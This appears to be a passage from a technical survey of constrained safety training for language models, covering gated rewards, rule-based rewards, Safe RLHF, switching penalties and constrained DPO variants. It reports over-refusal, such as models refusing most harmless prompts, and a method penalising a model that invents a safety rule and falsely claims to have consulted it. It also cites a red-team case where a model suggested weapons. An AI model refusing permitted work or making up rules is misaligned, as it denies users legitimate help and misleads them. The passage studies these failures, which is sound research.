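A gate replaces the graded safety score with a yes-or-no check. *Self-ReSET* (2026) gives a reward of 1 if the model responds safely to a harmful prompt, or answers a harmless prompt safely without refusing. Every other response gets 0. This discourages over-refusal, but a curt refusal of a harmful request gets the same reward as a constructive one. A gate can also be combined with other rewards. *SafeCtrl-RL* (2026), which trains an agent to choose prompts for a language model, multiplies quality by safety, then sets the reward to zero if safety falls below a threshold.

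Setting the reward to zero is a penalty only if acceptable answers earn more than zero. Raw reward-model scores can be negative, and replacing a score of −2 with 0 would reward the violation. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) avoids this by capping the reward at a low value:

$$r = \begin{cases} \min(-10,\, h) & \text{if the reasoning or the answer is unsafe} \\ \min(-5,\, h) & \text{if the answer is a refusal} \\ h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

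Here *h* is the score from a helpfulness reward model. Qwen3Guard, a model that classifies content as safe or unsafe, checks whether the answer is unsafe and whether it is a refusal. An unsafe answer with a helpfulness score of 8 gets −10, while a refusal normally gets −5. The best option is a safe answer that isn't a refusal, even when the prompt is harmful.

The Qwen team tested this reward on Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, against one that paid 1 for a safe answer and 0 for anything else. The test set contained 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones. These are the results without step-by-step reasoning:

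| Training | Safe, judged by Qwen3-235B | Safe, judged by WildGuard | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5% | 64.7% | 12.9% |
| Safety reward only | 99.7% | 100.0% | 96.6% |
| Gated reward | 86.5% | 98.1% | 5.3% |

With the safety reward alone, the model learned to refuse almost everything. Refusing the harmful prompts was acceptable, but if the 96.6 percent refusal rate covers the whole test set, the model must also have refused at least 64 percent of the harmless ones. The gated reward nearly eliminated refusals but made the model less safe. The size of that safety loss depends on the judge, since WildGuard classified about 2 percent of the answers as unsafe and Qwen3-235B classified more than 13 percent as unsafe. With reasoning switched on, the gated model's score on GPQA, a test of scientific knowledge, also fell from 55.9 percent before the training to 51.2 percent.

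A gate does not by itself cap the rate of violations. If the reference model gives the four answers in the first table equally often, training on the gated reward leaves 42 percent of answers in violation with β = 1, 13 percent with β = 0.2 and 1.3 percent with β = 0.1. An answer that violates the limit loses only the reward that a safe answer would have earned, which is not enough to rule out violations under a KL penalty.

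Gates can also leave training without a signal if every sampled answer to a prompt fails the check and earns the same reward, even when some answers are much closer to acceptable than others. The Qwen team removed prompts on which eight sampled answers were all safe or all unsafe. *SafeSearch* (2025) found that rewarding only the final answer did not lead a conversational model with a search tool to write safe search queries, so it added a separate reward for each query.

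### Judges as constraints

In Meta's constrained generative policy optimization (CGPO), Xu and colleagues start from an explicit constraint and enforce it with a gate. They maximise the reward on condition that every answer passes every judge and that the KL divergence from the reference model stays below a limit. A judge can be a program that runs code or checks a mathematical answer, or a language model that checks for unsafe content, factual errors or needless refusals. Each kind of task has its own reward model and judges.

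In the version closest to ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward is

$$R(x,y) = \begin{cases} \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,\bar y)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ passes every judge} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where *ȳ* is a baseline answer to the same prompt. A passing answer earns its Bradley-Terry probability of beating the baseline. Since this is always positive, failing a judge always costs something. Another factor shrinks the reward as the answer's probability rises above its value under the reference model, and reaches zero at the KL limit. Xu and colleagues chose this design because adjusting multipliers during training takes a lot of tuning, especially with many constraints.

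The tests used Llama 3 70B, which is much larger than the models in most studies of constrained alignment. A model trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, using one combined reward model and no judges, gave unsafe answers to 3 percent of adversarial prompts and refused 12 percent of harmless ones. The gated version refused only 4 percent of the harmless prompts but gave unsafe answers to 5 percent of the adversarial ones. A variant that trains on pairs of passing and failing answers had the lowest rate of unsafe answers, at 1 percent, but refused 24 percent of the harmless prompts. A third variant, which trains only on the best passing answer, gave unsafe answers to 2 percent of the adversarial prompts and refused 12 percent of the harmless ones.

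All three variants had the same formal limit of zero violations. Xu and colleagues prove that violations shrink towards zero under certain assumptions, but in practice the balance between safety and refusals depended on the algorithm. The judges clearly helped with programming, where a program can check the answer. On one coding test, PPO's score fell to almost zero, while the gated version reached 76 percent. Removing the judges caused a decline similar to PPO's. The comparison with and without judges covered coding and mathematics, so it doesn't show how much the safety judge contributed. CGPO also still uses weights, which the developer chooses in advance, to combine the updates from different tasks.

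### Rule-based rewards

An earlier OpenAI method adds points for following specific rules. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, break the policy into simple statements about an answer, for example that it contains an apology, criticises the user or complies with the request. A grader model estimates the probability φ_i that each statement is true, and the total reward is

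$$R_{\mathrm{tot}}(x,y) = R_{\mathrm{rm}}(x,y) + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

where *R*_rm comes from a reward model trained only on helpfulness. The rules depend on the request. Refusing earns points when someone asks for malware and loses them when the request is harmless. Someone who mentions self-harm should get a refusal that acknowledges their distress.

The total reward is a weighted sum, and the developers fit its weights to examples instead of guessing them. For each prompt, Mu and colleagues generated four answers of known quality, such as a perfect refusal, two flawed refusals and an answer with forbidden content. They then adjusted the weights to make the total reward at least one point higher for better answers than for worse ones. This takes a few minutes on a laptop, so developers can repeat it whenever they change the reward model. But the fit covers only the generated examples.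 If training produces a harmful answer with a much higher helpfulness score than any of them, that answer may still outscore a better one.

In a human evaluation, a model comparable in size to GPT-4 and trained only for helpfulness avoided unsafe content 93.6 percent of the time and complied with 98.1 percent of harmless requests. Adding human safety comparisons to the training raised the first figure to 100 percent but lowered the second to 84.7 percent, while adding rules instead gave 97.3 and 97.0 percent. Mu and colleagues prefer the rules, based on a combined score that weights safety and compliance equally. A developer more concerned about unsafe answers might choose the human data. On a separate set of unsafe prompts from real users, the model trained with rules gave unsafe answers 4.0 percent of the time, compared with 0.2 percent for the model trained on human data.

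Problems in human data can also be slow to find. The first model that Mu and colleagues trained on such data refused every harmless request in their test. The annotators had supplied too few examples of bad refusals, so the reward model scored needless refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. The researchers discovered this only after reinforcement learning and had to fix the data and train again. Rules penalize a needless refusal as soon as the model produces one.

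The method depends on an accurate grader. The largest grader judged the statements correctly 93.6 percent of the time on average, and the smallest only 43.8 percent. Rules also work better for behaviour that is easy to describe, such as apologising or refusing, than for qualities such as good writing. The later *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) awards points for safety and for complying with sensitive but acceptable requests, but gives a total of zero if the model invents a safety rule and falsely claims to have looked it up.

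### Why developers choose this route

The main attraction of writing limits into the reward is simplicity. The developer changes the reward but keeps the existing training loop, with no multiplier to update or keep from oscillating. Adding a rule may require only a new instruction for the grader and a quick refit of the weights, and adding a gate may require only another check.

Developers also don't have to choose an acceptable average cost, but they still have to make similar choices about which safety score counts as a failure, how many points a refusal loses and how severe a violation must be to score zero. Reaching a chosen violation rate, such as 2 percent, still takes the same trial and error as tuning a fixed penalty weight.

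Published results often don't show which reward produced them. OpenAI's September 2026 safety overview for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones. A product of scores, a gate or a constraint could each produce that pattern. Yuan and colleagues describe Anthropic's approach to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which favoured responses that complied with policy and were more helpful, without explicitly combining separate scores for helpfulness and harm.

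## Adjusting the safety weight during training

Safe RLHF replaces the fixed weight on harm with a multiplier that rises while the model's average cost is above a limit and falls while it is below. Dai and colleagues at Peking University introduced the method in 2023. Other researchers have since reused their data and models, so their design choices affect much of the evidence on constrained alignment.

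### Two sets of labels

Annotators first check each response against 14 categories of harm, from hate speech to financial crime, and mark it safe only if it poses no risk in any of them. They then rank several responses to the same prompt, once by helpfulness and once by harmlessness. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used the same procedure for a public dataset and required every safe response to rank above every harmful one on harmlessness. The harmlessness ranking therefore adds information to the safety labels only when it compares two safe responses or two harmful ones.

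Dai and colleagues got modestly higher agreement by asking annotators about helpfulness and harmlessness separately, but the gain is less clear in BeaverTails. In its larger release, which has 333,963 safety labels, annotators agreed on 62.4 percent of helpfulness comparisons and 60.9 percent of harmlessness comparisons, close to the 61.7 percent Dai and colleagues found for a single overall preference. But the BeaverTails annotators agreed 81.7 percent of the time on whether a response was safe. That yes-or-no label sets the zero point of the cost model, so the limit depends on the more reliable part of the data.

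The reward model trains on the helpfulness rankings in the usual way. The cost model *c* must rank responses by harm and also put each one on the correct side of zero, so its loss has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}_C = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(c(x,y_h)-c(x,y_l)\big)\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(s_h\,c(x,y_h)\big)+\log\sigma\big(s_l\,c(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

Here *y*_h is the more harmful response in a pair and *y*_l the less harmful one. The label *s* is +1 for a harmful response and −1 for a safe one. The second part in effect compares each response with an imaginary one on the border between safe and harmful, which scores zero.

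Suppose both responses are safe and the cost model scores them −1 and −3. The ranking part of the loss is 0.13 and the label part is 0.36. Adding 2 to both scores leaves the ranking part unchanged, but the first response now scores +1, which counts as harmful, and the label part rises to 1.63.

### A limit on the average

Dai and colleagues limit the average cost, E[*c*] ≤ *b*, in place of the limit on every response that they originally wanted. A threshold below zero leaves some margin for the harmful answers that an average can hide. The training problem becomes

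$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\;\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}[r] - \lambda\big(\mathbb{E}[c]-b\big)$$

with a KL penalty added during training. At each step the model answers a batch of prompts, and the reward and cost models score the answers. PPO then updates the model to increase *r* − λ*c*. Meanwhile a moving average of recent costs, *c̄*, provides the signal for updating λ:

$$\ln\lambda_{k+1} = \ln\lambda_k + \alpha\,\lambda_k\,(\bar c - b)$$

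Updating the logarithm of λ keeps λ above zero. With α = 0.04 and an average cost two points over the limit, one update raises λ by about 8 percent if it starts at 1, by 38 percent if it starts at 4, and by only 0.8 percent if it starts at 0.1. The weight therefore rises slowly after a long period within the limit has made it small, and it changes quickly when it is already high.

The KL penalty also differs from the textbook version. Dai and colleagues divide the combined score by 1 + λ, so that a large multiplier doesn't produce huge updates, and they split the KL penalty equally between the reward and the cost. The model then maximises the average of

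$$\frac{r-\lambda c}{1+\lambda} \;-\; \frac{\beta}{2}\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}$$

Multiplying through by 1 + λ gives a KL weight of β(1 + λ)/2 relative to the reward. This weight equals β when λ is 1 and grows with λ, so a high multiplier makes the model safer and also keeps it closer to the reference model than a fixed β would.

### Three rounds of training

Dai and colleagues applied the procedure three times, starting from Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, and called the resulting models Beaver-v1, Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3. Crowdworkers judged 53.08 percent of Alpaca-7B's answers to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45 percent of Beaver-v3's.

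The model also became more helpful. On the Elo scale, which converts pairwise wins into a rating, human judges rated Beaver-v3 above Alpaca-7B by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. Those gaps correspond to win rates of about 89 and 80 percent. When GPT-4 judged instead, the gain was smaller for helpfulness (245 points) and slightly larger for harmlessness (268).

The constraint was only one of several things that changed between Alpaca-7B and Beaver-v3. In each round the team collected new labels on the current model's answers and trained new reward and cost models. Other settings changed too:

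| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | Alpaca-7B | Beaver-v1 | Beaver-v2 |
| Limit on average cost | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Starting λ | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Step size α for λ | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Weight on supervised training | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| New prompts from red-teaming | No | Yes | Yes |

Because each round used the previous round's model as its reference, the KL penalty never held Beaver-v3 close to Alpaca-7B.

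Red-teaming means attacking the model to find prompts that produce harmful answers. When asked for the ideal murder weapon in one attack, Beaver-v1 declined but, in the same answer, suggested a small concealed knife or a semiautomatic gun. The researchers added successful attacks to the next round's training prompts and reserved 10 percent of the prompts from each red-teaming phase for the evaluation. The later models had therefore trained on the kinds of attack that appeared in the evaluation.

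The fall from 53.08 to 2.45 percent shows that the whole procedure worked on these prompts. To measure the multiplier's contribution, Dai and colleagues would have had to repeat all three rounds with a fixed weight and the same data collection. They also did not measure refusals of harmless requests separately. In another red-team example, Beaver-v2 explained the advantages of restricting access to education and Beaver-v3 refused to. Dai and colleagues present this as an improvement, but a student preparing for a debate might call it over-refusal.

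### Seven fixed weights

In the most direct test of the multiplier, during the first round, Dai and colleagues trained models on the reward *r* − ν*c*, with ν fixed at 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100, which they call reward shaping. GPT-4 compared the answers with Alpaca-7B's. Weights of 0.5 and below favoured helpfulness at the expense of harmlessness, and weights of 5 and above did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but Safe RLHF still did better on the two win rates taken together.

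This is a little surprising, because in theory a fixed weight equal to the final multiplier gives the same model. The right weight may have fallen between two of the values tested. The KL penalty may also explain part of the gap. If the fixed-weight runs used an ordinary penalty, its strength relative to the reward stayed at β, while in Safe RLHF it changed with λ. The two objectives then match only at a weight of 1. Training also stops before it reaches the theoretical optimum, so a model trained under a changing weight can end up different from one trained under the final weight throughout. Testing more closely spaced weights with the same KL scaling would help to separate these explanations. The experiment is good evidence that Safe RLHF found a good balance without a search over weights, but weaker evidence that no fixed weight could have found it.

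In further comparisons, training on one overall preference made the model much more helpful but improved harmlessness far less than Safe RLHF did. Using a safety classifier's raw output as the cost also improved harmlessness much less. Dai and colleagues conclude that the cost model needs rankings, which show the direction of improvement, as well as safety labels.

### Why the multiplier oscillates

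The multiplier responds to violations that have already happened, and the model takes time to respond to the multiplier. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* gives a small example in which this delay prevents training from settling. A single prompt has two possible answers, the first with a reward of 1 and the second with a reward of 0, and the limit allows the first answer at most 30 percent of the time. The reference model already gives the first answer 30 percent of the time, so the best solution is to change nothing. The correct multiplier is 1, at which both answers have the same weighted reward.

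Suppose λ starts at 0. The model gives the first answer more often, goes over the limit, and λ starts to rise. By the time λ reaches 1, the first answer's share is far above 30 percent, so λ keeps rising. The share then falls, but λ is well above 1 when the share returns to 30 percent, so the model keeps moving away from the first answer. The model is now well within the limit, so λ falls and the cycle begins again. With β = 0.05 and both step sizes at 0.6, ordinary updates kept oscillating and never reached the solution.

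The KL penalty damps this cycle by always pulling the model back towards the reference. In this example, if the model and the multiplier update simultaneously with equal step sizes, a calculation near the solution shows that they spiral inwards when the step size is below about 0.24 and outwards above that. The cutoff is proportional to β, so a weaker KL penalty requires smaller steps.

Oscillation matters because the usual theory covers only the average of all the models produced during training. That average can meet the limit even if half the models are too harmful and half are too cautious. A developer normally releases the last model, which could come from any point in the cycle.

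### Slowing λ before it overshoots

An optimistic update reduces the oscillation by extrapolating from the last change in the gradient. In its simplest form, it replaces the current gradient *g*_t with 2*g*_t − *g*_{t−1}. If the violation was 1.0 at the last step and is 0.6 now, the update uses 0.2. The multiplier therefore starts growing more slowly while the model is still over the limit, before the multiplier overshoots.

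The effect is easiest to see without any damping. Suppose one player chooses *x* to maximise *xy* and another chooses *y* to minimise it. The solution is *x* = *y* = 0. With a step size of 0.1, each ordinary simultaneous update moves the pair about 0.5 percent further from the solution, so after 1,000 updates it is about 145 times as far away as when it started. With the same step size, optimistic updates soon begin to move the pair about 0.5 percent closer each time.

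*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* proves that optimistic updates to both the model and the multipliers make the last model converge to the constrained solution, not only the average of the models across training steps. The distance to that solution shrinks by at least a constant factor at each step. The proof assumes that some model is strictly within every limit, that the reward scores are bounded, and that the reference model gives every response at least some minimum probability. It also assumes that training can choose any distribution over responses.

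For a neural network, the proof needs further conditions on how smoothly the output probabilities depend on the parameters and how accurate each update is. It then guarantees only that the model ends up near the best one the network can represent. The remaining error depends partly on the minimum probability of a response, which is tiny for a language model. Even a 100-token response in which every token has a probability of one half has a total probability of about 10⁻³⁰. The theorem explains why the method should be stable, but it gives little practical assurance about how close a particular model will be to that best one.

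The experiment used Alpaca-7B, the reward and cost models from Beaver-v1, and about 27,000 training prompts. The researchers chose settings to make ordinary updates unstable. They set the model's learning rate to 5 × 10⁻⁵, about 5 times the value Dai and colleagues used in their first round, and the step size for λ to 0.5, about 50 times the earlier value. The optimistic version met the safety limit and kept a competitive reward, while ordinary updates ended with worse safety. On the test prompts, the optimistic version scored better on both helpfulness and safety.

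The same reward and cost models supplied the training signal and the test scores, and no human judged the answers. The experiment applied the optimistic correction only to λ and updated the language model with ordinary PPO, so it tested a simpler algorithm than the one in the proof. The results show that the correction allows larger steps, but not that Safe RLHF oscillates at its original settings or that the Beaver models would have been better with optimistic updates.

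### Letting the model catch up

Another way to avoid oscillation is to train the model almost to convergence at one value of the multiplier λ, measure its average cost, adjust λ and train again. The model is then always close to the best one for the current λ, so the adjustments move λ downhill on the dual function. This function is convex, so λ does not cycle.

The step size still matters. Because β is so small in the two-answer example, raising λ by 0.01 near the solution lowers the share of the first answer by about 4 percentage points. A step of about 0.24 times the violation would land almost exactly on the solution, but steps larger than about 0.48 times the violation would overshoot by more each time.

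As with the optimistic method, the theory assumes that some model is strictly within the limits, and its guarantee depends on how well the network can represent arbitrary distributions. In experiments on PKU-SafeRLHF, this repeated updating came closer to the thresholds than a multiplier calculated once in advance. The drawback is that each adjustment requires another long period of training. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* also points out that training a network finds the best model for a given λ only approximately, so λ still responds to an imperfect signal.

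### A penalty that switches off

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, drop the adaptive multiplier. They maximise

$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - w\,\max\big(\mathbb{E}[c]-b,\;0\big)$$

with a fixed weight *w*. An ordinary penalty keeps rewarding the model for lowering its cost even when it is already within the limit. This one applies only while the average is over the limit.

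That difference makes the weight much easier to choose. In the earlier example of a model that could refuse, answer cautiously or answer harmfully, the correct weight was 1, and an ordinary penalty with a weight of 2 made the model refuse two thirds of the time. With the switching penalty, any weight of at least 1, including 2, gives exactly the constrained solution, in which each response is equally likely. A lower weight leaves the model over the limit, as it does with an ordinary penalty. The developer therefore needs only a weight that is large enough, such as the upper bound of 2.10 calculated for that example.

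Pandit and colleagues prove a looser guarantee. If rewards never exceed *R*_max in size and *w* is at least *R*_max/ε, the best solution exceeds the limit by at most ε. With rewards up to 10 and a tolerance of 0.1, *w* must be at least 100. Their proof assumes the constrained solution's average reward is non-negative. If rewards can range from −*R*_max to *R*_max, *w* must be twice as large. The theorem leaves out the KL penalty and assumes training finds the best possible model. It also limits only the average cost, as measured by the cost model, so "certifiable" doesn't mean every answer is safe.

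They chose a moderate weight by trying several values, and acknowledge that the right choice depends on the task. A weight of 30 brought all the test answers within the safe region but made many of them much less helpful. At the exact optimum, a weight above the necessary minimum should not reduce helpfulness, so the actual training evidently did not match the theory. In their comparison run, where the weight varied between 3 and 10, many answers to jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request, remained in the unsafe region.

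### Separating the penalty from the cost model

Pandit and colleagues also replaced the cost model, arguing that rankings can push the scores of safe responses above zero, into the harmful range. In their example, a safe response scores −0.9 and is often compared with a slightly less safe one. Five responses give ten comparisons but only five safety labels, and the slightly less safe response ends up at about +0.1.

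But Dai and colleagues' published loss repeats the safety labels in every comparison, so the labels don't become outnumbered. With one label term for each ranking term, the second response in the example settles at −0.45, which is safe. The argument therefore doesn't apply to the loss as written.

The Safe RLHF cost model may still make mistakes for other reasons. Pandit and colleagues report that it marked 422 of 466 safe responses as harmful in a test on Safe RLHF data, which is hard to reconcile with Dai and colleagues' reported accuracy of at least 84.5 percent. Such errors would keep λ high even when the language model's answers were already safe.

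The replacement is a classifier that gives the probability that a response is harmful. Pandit and colleagues trained it from Llama 2 7B Chat on 2,500 labelled responses, including harmless ones that contain alarming words. Dai and colleagues had found that a classifier worked poorly as a cost, so the better result here may come from the examples or the starting model rather than from dropping the rankings.

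To separate the two changes, Pandit and colleagues trained a model with each combination of cost model and training method. Human evaluators judged the answers:

| Cost model | Training method | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Adaptive multiplier | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| Safe RLHF | Switching penalty | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| New classifier | Adaptive multiplier | 75.3% | 65.6% |
| New classifier | Switching penalty | 93.6% | 90.3% |

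With the original cost model, the switching penalty raised the share of safe answers by 6.3 percentage points. Changing only the cost model raised it by 11.3 points. Together, the two changes raised it by 29.6 points, much more than the sum of their separate effects, so the penalty alone doesn't explain most of the improvement.

The difference in scale between the cost models could explain some of this. The new classifier's scores lie between 0 and 1, with a limit of 0.5, so the average can exceed the limit by at most 0.5. At the first-round settings in Safe RLHF, even the largest possible violation would raise λ from 1 by only about 0.5 percent per update. If Pandit and colleagues kept those settings, the multiplier had little chance to grow enough, and the third row of the table reflects poor tuning more than a weakness of adaptive weights. The test prompts also came from the same curated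 collection as the classifier's training data, which probably favours the new cost model.

On a larger set of 1,172 prompts, people preferred the full method to Safe RLHF in 59 percent of comparisons for harmlessness and 54 percent for helpfulness, counting ties as half a win. This advantage is modest. The gap was much larger on 120 unseen jailbreak prompts, where 106 of the new model's answers were classified as safe, compared with 22 of Safe RLHF's. However, the jailbreak result may favor the new model, because it was trained using the classifier that scored the answers.

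These results weaken the claim that safety training needs an adaptive multiplier. With the same cost model, a fixed coefficient did at least as well as the adaptive run it was compared with. But this penalty switches on and off in response to the measured cost, whereas the seven fixed weights that Dai and colleagues tested applied all the time. If *w* is 2 and the correct multiplier is 1, the penalty has to be active about half the time to hold the model at the limit. The penalty still adapts to violations, without a separate multiplier that builds up and overshoots. The developer needs a reliable estimate of the average cost, because a small error near the limit can switch the whole penalty on or off.

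## Constrained training without a reinforcement-learning loop

Safe RLHF takes a lot of compute, mainly because the model must write new answers before every update and separate models must then score them for helpfulness and harm. DPO avoids this loop by learning from existing pairs of answers. Plain DPO cannot enforce a limit, however, so researchers have tried to add one without bringing the loop back. Most of their methods still need a value for λ, and they differ mainly in how they find it.

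### Relabelling the pairs as λ changes

Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, alternate between DPO and small adjustments to λ. They start with a reference model, a dataset of response pairs, a reward model, a cost model and a limit *b* on the average cost. After scoring every response once, they repeat four steps:

1. In each pair, label the response with the higher *r* − λ*c* as preferred.
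2. Train a model on these labels with DPO.
3. Sample answers from the new model and measure their average cost *c̄*.
4. Change λ by α(*c̄* − *b*), where α is a small step size.

The output is the model with the highest average reward among those that met the limit.

Suppose one response has a reward of 3 and a cost of 2, and the other has a reward of 1 and a cost of −2. The more helpful response is labeled as preferred when λ is below 0.5, and the safer one when λ is above 0.5, so changing λ relabels the same pair of responses.

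The theory behind the method requires random labels. At λ = 0.4 the two combined scores are 2.2 and 1.8, so under the Bradley-Terry model the safer response should still win 40 percent of the time. Liu and colleagues always pick the response with the higher score, which takes less computation but discards the size of the difference between the scores. When the same response always wins, the model can keep lowering the DPO loss by widening the gap in probability between the two responses, so β no longer determines where training should stop, and the exact link to the constrained problem is lost.

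For their experiment they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on BeaverTails, then ran up to 15 rounds of the procedure on 15,000 pairs with a limit of 0. In each round they estimated the average cost from four answers to each of 1,000 prompts. λ settled near 0.4. They tested the models on 2,000 other prompts:

| Model | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 1.78 | 10.63 |
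| Plain DPO | 6.16 | 12.45 |
| Beaver-v1 (Safe RLHF) | 0.39 | −11.64 |
| Constrained DPO, λ = 1 | 2.90 | −9.47 |
| Constrained DPO, λ = 0.4 | 4.26 | −0.58 |

Plain DPO made the model more helpful and slightly more harmful. The λ = 0.4 model met the limit and scored much higher on reward than Beaver-v1, but Beaver-v1 was much safer than the limit required. The λ = 1 model is a fairer comparison. Its reward was 2.5 points higher than Beaver-v1's, and its cost was 2.2 points higher. Beaver-v1 also started from a different model, Alpaca-7B.

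An average of −0.58 is not very reassuring, because the cost scores of individual answers varied widely. If they followed a bell curve, nearly half of the λ = 0.4 model's answers would score above zero, which means harmful. When asked how to smuggle goods across a border, the λ = 0.4 model gave instructions, while the λ = 1 model talked mostly about licences and customs declarations.

### Calculating λ before training

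Constrained DPO needs a new training run for every value of λ. Huang and colleagues need only one, because they estimate the right λ from the reference model's own answers. The optimal model for any λ is a reweighted version of the reference model, so reweighting a sample of reference answers also predicts that model's average cost. For one prompt with *K* sampled answers, the prediction is

$$\hat c(\lambda) = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,c_k}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k}, \qquad w_k = \exp\!\left(\frac{r_k-\lambda c_k}{\beta}\right)$$

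In the earlier example with a refusal, a cautious answer and a harmful one, setting β = 1 and λ = 0.5 gives weights of 1.65, 2.72 and 4.48. The predicted cost is (4.48 − 1.65)/8.85 = 0.32, which matches the table for that example. Repeating this arithmetic is enough to predict the cost for another λ.

The model-based version, MoCAN, takes a reference model, a set of prompts, a reward model, a cost model and a required safety improvement. It has these steps:

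1. Sample several answers to each prompt from the reference model and score them.
2. Minimise the dual function on these scores to find λ.
3. Label pairs of answers at random, with Bradley-Terry probabilities based on *r* − λ*c*.
4. Run DPO once on the labelled pairs.

The output is a single trained model. A developer who wants a different limit can reuse the scores from the first step but has to run DPO again with the new λ.

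The preference-based version, PeCAN, is for developers who have human comparisons but no reward or cost model. They first train two models with DPO, one on the helpfulness labels and one on the safety labels. Each model then supplies a score. For safety, it is

$$s(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{safe}}(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}$$

This score equals the underlying safety score minus an unknown amount that depends only on the prompt. That amount cancels because the limit is a margin over the reference model's score. The developers calculate λ from the two sets of scores, relabel the pairs and run DPO a third time to get the final model.

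Both versions estimate λ from answers that the final model may rarely give. Huang and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. With β = 0.1, which they used in some of their comparisons, an answer that scores one point higher than another gets about 22,000 times the weight, so a few answers can determine the estimate. If the reference model writes the best answer to a prompt once in 10,000 attempts, 128 samples have about a 1 percent chance of including it.

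In the experiments, Alpaca-7B was trained on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, which has about 27,000 training pairs, using the reward and cost models from the first round of Safe RLHF. The trained models nearly met the required margins, which ranged from −1.4 to 5.4 points. When GPT-4 Turbo compared their answers with the original model's, MoCAN gave a better trade-off than Beaver-v1 or DPO trained on either set of labels.

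Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, got much less favourable results when they reran the public code and scored the answers with a newer pair of reward and cost models. With λ between 0.1 and 2, only 40 to 50 percent of the MoCAN models' answers counted as safe. PeCAN reached 91 percent at λ = 3.2, but was barely more helpful than a model with supervised fine-tuning alone. The results may differ partly because Huang and colleagues had measured the margins with the same cost model they used in training.

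### Training for one objective at a time

Wachi and colleagues replace the combined objective with two ordinary training runs, one for helpfulness and one for safety. This works because, as shown earlier, the closed-form optimum splits into a reward factor and a safety factor. If π_r is the best model for the reward alone, the constrained solution is

$$\pi^*(y|x) \;\propto\; \pi_r(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{-c(x,y)}{\beta/\lambda^*}\right)$$

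The right-hand side is the usual solution for a model with reward −*c*, reference model π_r and KL coefficient β/λ*. So a developer can train for helpfulness first, then use the resulting model as the new reference model and train it for safety with KL coefficient β/λ*.

The three-response example confirms this. After training for reward alone, the refusal has a probability of 0.09, the cautious answer 0.24 and the harmful answer 0.67. The safety step at λ = 1 multiplies these by *e*, 1 and 1/*e*. All three products are about 0.24, so rescaling them to sum to 1 gives each response a probability of one third, as in the constrained solution.

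Stepwise alignment for constrained policy optimization (SACPO) takes a reference model, a helpfulness dataset, a safety dataset, β and a chosen value of β/λ. The datasets can have different prompts and different kinds of label. DPO needs pairs, but KTO, a related method, needs only a good or bad label for each response. The output is the model after the second step. Developers can also start from a published model already trained for helpfulness and run only the safety step.

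SACPO does not find λ, so developers have to train the safety step at several values of β/λ and test the results. A variant, P-SACPO, reduces this work. Wachi and colleagues train one safety model with a deliberately high multiplier, λ_high, then average its parameters with those of the helpfulness model. To see why this might work, suppose that a developer could mix the log-probabilities of the two models instead, with a share *q* for the safety model:

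$$\pi_r^{\,1-q}\;\pi_{r-\lambda_{\mathrm{high}}c}^{\;q} \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r-q\,\lambda_{\mathrm{high}}\,c}{\beta}\right)$$

This is exactly the optimal model for a multiplier of *q*λ_high. The experiment used λ_high = 10, so an equal mix would correspond to λ = 5. Averaging parameters differs from averaging log-probabilities, but it often works reasonably well for models that share a starting point.

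The experiments tested both methods on Alpaca-7B with the PKU-SafeRLHF data. GPT-4 judged helpfulness on 129 harmless prompts and safety on 83 red-team prompts. The two sets were kept separate because, in early trials, GPT-4 had rated safe models as more helpful than people did. Models trained for helpfulness with DPO or KTO, then for safety with DPO, beat Safe RLHF on both measures. With only 83 safety prompts, though, a win rate near 50 percent has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

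As the theory predicts, the order of the steps made little difference in most runs. But at the strongest safety setting, training for safety first gave a noticeably worse model. KTO also worked much worse than DPO for the safety step, and Wachi and colleagues have no firm explanation for either result. One possible cause is that the training data is fixed. By the second step, the model no longer writes like the one that produced the pairs, so the safety labels may not cover the mistakes it now makes.

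Errors in λ can matter a great deal when β is small. Wachi and colleagues prove upper bounds on the lost reward and on the safety violation, and both contain a factor that grows exponentially with the error in λ divided by β. If safety scores lie between −1 and 1 and β = 0.1, an error of 0.1 in λ multiplies this factor by about 7. These bounds describe the worst case, so the actual loss may be far smaller.

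### Never letting an unsafe response win

Kim and colleagues dispense with λ by returning to the limit that Safe RLHF relaxed, which forbids every unsafe response. They treat an unsafe response as having a reward of minus infinity. The exponential formula then gives it a probability of zero, and the safe responses keep their usual weights:

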